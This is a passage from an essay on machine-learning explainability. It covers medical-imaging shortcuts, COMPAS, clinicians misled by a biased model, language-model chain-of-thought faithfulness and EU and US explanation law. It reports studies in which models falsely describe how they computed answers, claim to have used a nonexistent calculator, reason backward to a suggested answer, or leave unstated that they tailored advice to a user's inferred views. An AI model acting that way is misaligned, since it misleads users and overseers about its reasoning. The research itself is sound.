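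Such problems may have kept many models from being used on patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and names shortcuts as one major reason. DeGrave thought the COVID-19 models were rarely or never used clinically. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

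### Race, age and the COMPAS score

American courts use COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. It draws on up to 137 questionnaire items, and its maker, Northpointe, has not published everything needed to recalculate it. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida. According to Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017), ProPublica found that among defendants who committed no further crimes, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk. White defendants who reoffended were disproportionately likely to be labeled low risk.

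ProPublica also fitted a simpler model to the scores to find out what they depended on. In this model, black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same sex with the same criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, dispute the inference that COMPAS itself responds to race, because ProPublica didn't know how COMPAS uses age and had to assume a form for the relationship between age and the score.

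A wrong assumption about how a score depends on age can make race appear to affect the score. Suppose that a score depends only on age, and is 10 at age 20, 4 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. In one racial group, half the defendants are 20 and half are 60. In the other, everyone is 40. An analyst assumes that the score falls in a straight line with age. For the first group, her line runs from 10 to 2 and passes through 6 at age 40. Members of the second group score only 4, so her model subtracts 2 points for belonging to that group. The model reproduces every score exactly, even though race has no effect on the score.

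To find out how COMPAS treats age, Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's documentation, which describes the unrounded score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. Only the two ages can lower the score. At any age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone whose first arrest was recent and who has the lowest value on every subscale. If the documentation is right, and the data contain such a person at most ages, the lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

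COMPAS scores fall more slowly as people get older. In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) estimate that each year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 until about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. The score for violent crime falls fastest among the youngest, by 0.205 a year until about age 22. After subtracting the estimated effect of age, Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

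This casts doubt on ProPublica's inference from its fitted model, but it doesn't prove that race has no other influence. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items used for the work and education subscale and none of the 10 used for the substance abuse subscale. If hardly any 18-year-old has the lowest possible value for work and education, for instance, the lowest scores could form a curve even if the formula is linear in age. Race could also plausibly affect the score indirectly through the missing items, one of which asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage.

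The dispute about age also does not affect ProPublica's count of wrong labels, which compares the labels with what people later did and requires no assumption about the formula. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would be as unfair by this measure. This shows that unequal error rates are not evidence that a formula uses race. But a defendant wrongly labeled high risk bears the consequences whether or not the formula uses race, so people can still object to the unequal error rates. Northpointe disagreed with all of ProPublica's claims of racial bias.

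The complete formula would have shown how COMPAS uses age and whether race is an input, and it would have let defendants check their own scores. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the paper, mentions a Mr. Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of an error. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal histories and low scores, but without the formula and all its inputs they could not tell whether those scores were errors.

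### How clinicians respond to a biased model

These cases became known because somebody looked for an error and found one. They don't show how often explanations mislead people, since nobody has counted the errors that went unnoticed or the models that turned out to be sound. In the pneumonia and X-ray cases, the researchers found the problem themselves and did not measure what doctors would have concluded, so these cases also don't show that any doctor was misled.

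An experiment can measure this by giving doctors a model with a known bias. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published one such experiment in *JAMA* in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It included 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

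Each clinician judged two patients without a model and six with one. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 were randomly assigned to see image explanations along with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. Each accuracy with a model in the table is the clinicians' accuracy without one plus the reported change.

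| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations did not help clinicians recognize biased models. The accuracy figures alone don't rule out some benefit, because the confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. But explanations did not undo the harm, since even at the favorable end of the interval in the last row, clinicians were 4.9 points less accurate than they had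 been without any model.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. A model that behaved like the biased one for more than about a fifth of patients, and like the standard one for the rest, would lower clinicians' overall accuracy. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third. These estimates are rough because the underlying figures are uncertain. They also don't show how many hospital models are this biased, since the researchers chose the biased predictions for the experiment.

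The clinicians had the medical knowledge that, Chen and colleagues argue, a person needs to detect a model's errors from an explanation. This knowledge wasn't enough, according to Jabbour, because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient looks old, and its heat map marks the collarbone. The doctor has to realize that the prediction depended on the collarbone, that a collarbone is no sign of pneumonia, and that the network may be using it to estimate age. She then has to trust her own judgment over the prediction.

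The experts in the pneumonia project had an easier task, because a rule that asthma lowers risk identifies a feature and the direction of its effect, so a doctor can immediately disagree with it. A written warning that the model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia might help doctors in the same way. Jabbour and colleagues compared predictions with and without image explanations, so their results don't show whether a written warning would help.

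## Language models that explain themselves

The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to interpret a highlighted collarbone themselves. A language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time, could produce a written explanation, such as "I judged pneumonia more likely because the patient is over 80." A doctor could dispute that explanation as easily as the asthma rule.

Ordinary software computes a SHAP attribution from the model by a fixed rule, and a reader who knows the rule knows what the number measures. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation comes from the same trained parameters as its other text, and no separate method examines the model. A sentence with "because" in it may describe what caused the answer, give a good argument for it, or repeat what people usually write after such an answer, and nothing in the text shows which. The text is also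 fluent whether or not it is correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues warn in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people may rely on wrong responses because they sound convincing.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. Writing out the reasoning often improves the answer, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought. Because each new word depends on the text so far, a chain of thought can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

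Suppose the loan applicant's bank replaces its formula with a language model, which writes: "The applicant has little in savings, and people with little in savings often miss payments, so I recommend refusal." She might conclude that her savings caused the refusal, that the model learned this pattern from borrowers' records, and that people with little in savings do often miss payments. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. The bank could test the first by changing the savings figure in her application and running the model again. The second depends on the training data, since the model may have learned the claim from newspaper articles instead of borrowers' records. Only repayment records can settle the third, and they might support it even if her savings had no effect on the decision.

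### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares what Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does internally with what it writes about itself. The researchers trained a second network to stand in for parts of the model. This network's units, called features, often respond to a recognizable concept, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced how these features affected one another and the answer.

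For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path is approximate. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path deals with the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
3. The two results combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest is 85, so the approximate path can be off by a few units without spoiling the answer.

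When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The researchers repeated their analysis on this longer exchange and found the same features behind the answer as before.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to add through training that rewarded any internal method that produced the right digits. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe carrying. That text could hardly have described the model's own features, because nobody had observed them yet.

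The explanation is mostly wrong about what caused the answer, although 6 + 9 did matter. It is good evidence that the training text contains many descriptions of carrying. A reader who only wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95 can also use it to check the answer by following the steps. A self-explanation can therefore justify an answer well while describing the model badly, so checking the steps doesn't show that the model used them.

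### How much the internal analysis covers

The analysis is itself an explanation with limits. Its authors report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, that the second network only approximates the parts it replaces. The remaining discrepancies go into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

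The method also does not explain how attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, works. It can show that a hint affected an answer but not why the model used the hint. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where these researchers publish, explains part of this and lists many open questions about the rest.

Lindsey and colleagues tested their diagrams by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 also helps the model predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 appeared in 1995. When they replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. These experiments are good evidence that the paths in the diagram exist. The evidence that the model did nothing like carrying is weaker, because the analysis could have missed such a step.

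The same reservation applies to another example, in which the model had to compute the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation but could not rule one out. Here, though, a reader can reject the explanation without analyzing the model's internals, because the model had no calculator.

In a variation, the prompt said that a person had worked out the problem and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the analysis showed that it worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain of thought led to that one. On a problem the model could solve, which required the square root of 64, it got 8 regardless of the suggestion. Changing the suggestion showed whether the model was working out the answer or reasoning from the suggested one, but someone who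 sees only one chain of thought can't make this comparison.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can run such comparisons on many questions without looking inside the model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did so by rearranging the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often followed this pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it pointed to a wrong answer. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern but gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

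In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test on reasoning models. They added six kinds of hints, including an expert's supposed opinion, a visual pattern and a clue in metadata, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They then examined the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

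Young applied the same six kinds of hints to 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, giving 41,832 answers. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a desire to agree with someone and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. A reader would therefore need to know how often the particular model acknowledges the particular kind of influence.

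These percentages also depend on how acknowledgments are classified. Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is much too large for the choice of method to explain.

A model's final answer is less complete than the reasoning that precedes it. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are summaries, which leave things out. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), classified 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The hint appeared in neither the chain of thought nor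 the final answer in 11.8% of these cases, and someone who read only the final answers would have missed it in more than half.

A chain of thought can mention a hint without stating that the model used it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a stricter standard and counted only chains of thought that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appeared either in her message or in a document the model retrieved with a tool. Some versions stated the preference, while others required the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

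All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a retrieved document, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. So if an assistant finds a person's views in her emails, she is less likely to learn that they shaped its advice than if she had stated them in her question.

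Chance may explain some of this difference. An answer counted as following the preference if it took the preferred side, which happened in roughly half the eligible cases. Gema and colleagues used only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but a model that ignored a retrieved document could still take the preferred side by chance. The model would then have no tailoring to mention in its chain of thought.

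### What an omission shows

A chain of thought that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent, but an omission doesn't show that the rest of the text is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any short narrative has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing models more computation made them mention hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

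Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought. For example, a hint might make a model more likely to bring up evidence for one option, which might then lead it to choose that option. A reader would then be right to think that the stated evidence led to the answer, but still wouldn't know why the model brought up that evidence and not the evidence on the other side. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint adds a slight bias at many points in the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. It proposes regenerating the reasoning from different points to see where the likely answer shifts.

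Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be faithful without describing every operation. They require that altering a step can alter the answer (causal relevance), that the answer depends on the stated reasoning (causal dependence), and that the text includes every critical cause (completeness). They are inconsistent about whether the reasoning must also be correct (soundness). They say soundness isn't strictly required, because a model may reason badly, but then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. Someone looking for errors needs a text that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning.

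They also distinguish failures by what a reader can still learn from the text, as the table shows.

| What goes wrong | Example | What the text is still good for | Who could detect the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rationalizes an answer it got from elsewhere | It invents a cosine of 0.8 to reach a suggested answer of 4 | Nothing about how it chose the answer | Someone who can rerun it with a different suggestion |
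| The model silently corrects an error | It writes that the triangle's third side is 16 and then uses 13 | The answer may be right although a stated step is wrong | Any careful reader |
| The model uses a shortcut it doesn't report | It adds 36 and 59 partly by approximation | Part of the story, after independent checks | Someone with access to its internal activity |

Barez and colleagues describe the text in the last row of the table as lossy rather than false. That is too generous to the addition example, because the model reported carrying a 1 and the internal analysis found no such step. An ordinary reader can detect only one of the table's failures by reading, the silent correction, and it is the one least likely to leave her with a wrong answer.

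### What readers make of reasoning text

A faithful chain of thought is useful only if people can tell how its parts relate to each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 native English speakers with university degrees could do this. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had produced the texts while solving 15 grade-school math problems.

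To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Participants saw the text up to the later sentence and had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

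Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science, more education, more experience with AI and more time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for texts by Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, so people reading those texts were expecting connections that the test didn't find.

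In one problem, a man runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts by considering what to find first. Readers might naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters.

This example also shows a limit of the test. The original problem still gave the model the 60 meters, so deleting the restatement changed nothing. That doesn't prove the restatement had no effect when it was there. And a model that begins its next sentence differently may go on to solve the problem in the same way. Levy and colleagues therefore measured whether people can predict the effect of removing a sentence, not whether they understand the overall solution, which may be easier. But someone who wants to know what would have changed the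 model's output is asking the kind of question that participants got wrong.

People are also more confident in a model's answers when the explanations are longer, even if the extra text doesn't make the answers more accurate, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between what a model "knows" and what people think it knows the calibration gap, and they narrowed it by making the wording of explanations reflect the model's own uncertainty. In the Anthropic test, the chains of thought that omitted a hint were longer than those that mentioned it. If that holds more widely, people may be more confident in explanations that are less complete.

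Researchers also rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers that used them and had a language model classify each paper's claims about them. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation, for example because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading it. These included 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. The classification is rough because the language model had only excerpts. Unlike Levy's participants, these researchers were specialists who could have tested the assumption.

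### What models can report about themselves

Models have some information about themselves that they can put into words. Binder and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied saliency maps) trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that the model predicted its behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. The first model apparently had information that an outside observer lacked.

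Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal state. In concept injection, researchers add the activity associated with a concept to the model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. They know the right answer because they made the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe such states accurately, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered the internal state at different positions in a text while leaving the words unchanged, so the model could not find the answer by reading the text. It identified internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and which position it names.

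Other results are less favorable. When Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points out that apparent self-knowledge may come from similarity, since a model can predict another model well if the two are alike. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states respond to changes in those states, but that asking for a rating also changes the states. It concludes that nobody should use such a rating as a measurement without showing that it tracks the state before the question.

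These experiments mostly test simple reports, such as whether something has changed. A model's success at these is little evidence that it could explain why it refused a loan, because that explanation would have to cover many causes at once.

A report can also be true without coming from any self-examination. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses this concern for reports about internal states in general, and the concern is especially relevant to reports about architecture. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, because it learned to write that from its training text. A model with a different architecture could have learned the same sentence from the same text, so a reader can't infer the architecture from the sentence alone, however often it is true.

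Models' explanations are somewhat more informative about what the models learned from their training data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* cites several studies in which models learned a rule from examples and could sometimes, but not reliably, state it. A model trained on a bank's past decisions might correctly write that it favors applicants with savings. This would tell an applicant something about the model's behavior, and the bank could check the claim by varying applicants' savings. But the rule doesn't show how many decisions it came from or how carefully the bank recorded them. If the applicant asks the model for these details, it may produce a confident answer based on other text about banks. The developer's documentation of the data, such as the descriptions that Anik and Bunt tested, is a better source.

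## What law and official guidance say people must be told

A company that expects complaints has little reason to volunteer information about its training data or its model's limits, so what the loan applicant learns may depend on what the law requires. Several legal texts entitle people to information about automated decisions, but they differ on what people should be able to do with it, and few require companies to disclose anything about training data.

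### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company uses solely automated means to make a decision that significantly affects her. The regulation's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but its article on automated decisions does not. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) described that article as open to several interpretations.

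The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company objected that it had a trade secret to protect, but an Austrian court ruled against it in 2019.

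The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her counted equally towards it. According to the Viennese court that later handled enforcement, this information indicated very good credit, although she had actually been assessed as a bad risk even for €10 a month. The company may therefore have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

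The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the explanation must be concise and intelligible however complex the calculation is. The court derived these requirements from the explanation's purpose, since people can't effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. In effect, the explanation must be faithful, so if equal weighting did not produce the assessment the operator used, the company has to explain what did.

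The Viennese court's expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sovrano and colleagues compare the problem to that of an investigator who has hundreds of hours of excellent footage from security cameras outside a bank and needs only the three seconds in which a suspect walks past. Hardly anyone could work with the weights of a neural network, though the loan applicant could work with her bank's original formula.

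The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A counterfactual and a set of ICE curves both fit this description. The bank's counterfactual would not be enough, because it doesn't show that the bank also used the applicant's income.

The bank would also have to choose which features to vary. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. Since the court wants people to be able to contest decisions, the explanation should cover such features even if the person can't change them.

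The judgment doesn't require companies to describe the training data or say how often the model is wrong. The explanation it does require would allow the loan applicant to object that her recorded balance was out of date or that her age had counted against her, but she could not learn from it that nearly all the training data came from salaried people and that the model works badly for the self-employed.

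CK also had no way to check what the company told her, so the expert proposed giving her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not make this a minimum requirement. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may then have to rely on that authority or court to check the explanation for her. The CJEU also ruled that countries can't decide the matter in advance, as Austrian law did by generally excluding access that would compromise a trade secret.

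The right applies even if one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company making the decision "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. If the applicant's bank buys its model from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and those in certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed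 many of these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems owe deployers instructions for interpreting the output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
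| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models owe the public a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| 86 | Deployers owe affected people an explanation of certain decisions | 2 August 2026, with the complications described below |

Under Article 13, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must cover the system's capabilities, the limits of its performance and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. Günther and colleagues think that explanation cards, which state what follows from an explanation, could help meet these requirements. A card could meet only some of them, because it describes the model's behavior around one case, not its accuracy or training data.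 The vendor must also give the instructions to the bank but need not give them to the applicant.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee a system, such as a loan officer who reviews its recommendations. The system must enable them to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines, and override it. In Jabbour's experiment, image explanations did not enable clinicians to recognize a biased model, so an explanation alone may not be enough to meet this standard. Under a related duty, providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since the 2026 amendment they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

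Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. It doesn't cover a bank's ordinary credit model, which is not general-purpose. According to the act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. A reader might learn from it that a model's training text came from news sites and public forums, but not how the model performs on people like her.

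Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank might tell the applicant that a program recommended refusal, that a loan officer agreed, and that the main elements were her income and savings. The article doesn't require the bank to describe the training data, the kind of model or its limits.

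Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let them challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a human plays a real part in making the decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

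Article 86 seems to have kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, since it is in Chapter IX of the act and the amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how a person could use the right before December 2027. She may also not know that she has a reason to ask. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that deployers will have to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, but that duty has also moved to the later dates.

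The duty may not apply to older systems. The amended act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. I read the exemption as covering Article 86. If so, a private bank that installs a model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design would not owe the applicant an explanation under the AI Act, though it might still owe her one under the GDPR.

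### Guidance about limits

Official guidance sometimes asks for more than these laws do, but following it is voluntary. In 2018, the European Commission set up an expert group on trustworthy AI. Sovrano and colleagues take its guidelines to mean that people should learn how a system works, why it reached its conclusion and which data its developers used for training. The group also wanted explanations adapted to the reader's expertise. Sovrano and colleagues doubt that a single explanation can suit readers with different expertise. A short explanation will leave out details that some readers need, and those details will be hard to find in a complete one.

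The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

1. **Explanation.** The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. **Meaningful.** The intended readers can understand them.
3. **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
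4. **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

NIST points out that a system can satisfy the first principle with an explanation that is wrong or unintelligible, which is why the second and third are necessary. It illustrates the fourth with a program that identifies birds. If someone gives the program a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming the most likely species.

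A bank that followed the fourth principle would have its program decline to score an applicant unlike anyone in its training data. This would protect her from the problem of sparse data even if she didn't understand it. But the principle doesn't address the limits of explanations. A program could be well within its competence when it scores an applicant and still give her an attribution that she mistakes for the effect a raise would have on her score.

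### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders either to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender cannot merely say that an applicant failed to reach the required score.

The regulation's official commentary, as it read in 2025, advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Such a notice is similar to a feature attribution without the numbers.

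The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison can reverse the ranking of the loan applicant's income and balance.

A bank whose model uses only two features can list both, but if the model uses forty, the choice of method could determine which reasons the applicant sees. The rule doesn't require the bank to tell her which comparison it made, so she can't work out how much more she would need to earn or save. She also learns nothing about the training data or the model's errors.

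### What the reader should be able to do

| Text | What the reader should be able to do | Training data | Kind of model | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted by the CJEU | Understand an automated decision and contest it | Not required | Procedure and principles applied | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | Where appropriate | Characteristics relevant to explaining the output | Required |
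| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it | Not specified | Not specified | Required |
| AI Act, Article 53 (public summary) | Not stated in the article | Required | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not stated in the article | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| NIST's principles | Understand the explanation | Not specified | Reasons or process | The system should recognize its own |
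| US credit rules | Not stated in the rule | Not required | Not required | Not required |

An explanation can fail the standard set by the GDPR judgment and Articles 13 and 14 even if every statement in it is true. If CK can't understand from the explanation why she was judged a bad risk, the company has not met the court's requirement. A US lender, by contrast, meets its duty by listing the correct factors, even if the applicant draws the wrong conclusion from them. Article 86 falls between these two standards. Its phrase "clear and meaningful" must mean meaningful to somebody, but the article doesn't state for what purpose.

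Deployers and overseers get the fullest information about limits. This makes some sense because they can act on it in every case, but the applicant is the one with a reason to contest a particular decision. A bank could pass on to her the relevant parts of the vendor's instructions, such as a known weakness with self-employed people, but Article 86 doesn't clearly require it to.

### Compliance

CK's case shows how slowly such a right can take effect, though one case can't show how common such delays are. The 2019 ruling in her favor became final, but the company gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. More than five years after the ruling, the CJEU gave its interpretation and left the Viennese court to apply it. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article on the AI Act, reports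 that scholars doubt how well the right can work in practice, partly because complex models are hard to explain in terms people understand.

Evidence of compliance with Articles 13 and 14 can't exist yet, since neither applies before December 2027. Günther and colleagues note that European standards bodies are still drafting the technical standards that providers will rely on heavily. Once the EU has published references to those standards, authorities will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the act. The standards could therefore largely determine whether the instructions have to state which conclusions a deployer may draw.

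None of the legal texts requires lenders to test whether applicants understand their explanations. The experiments on disclosure used materials written by researchers, so they don't show how people read lenders' notices, but they do give a reason to test the CJEU's suggestion before relying on it. An applicant who assumed the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, as most of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did, might contest the wrong part of the decision.
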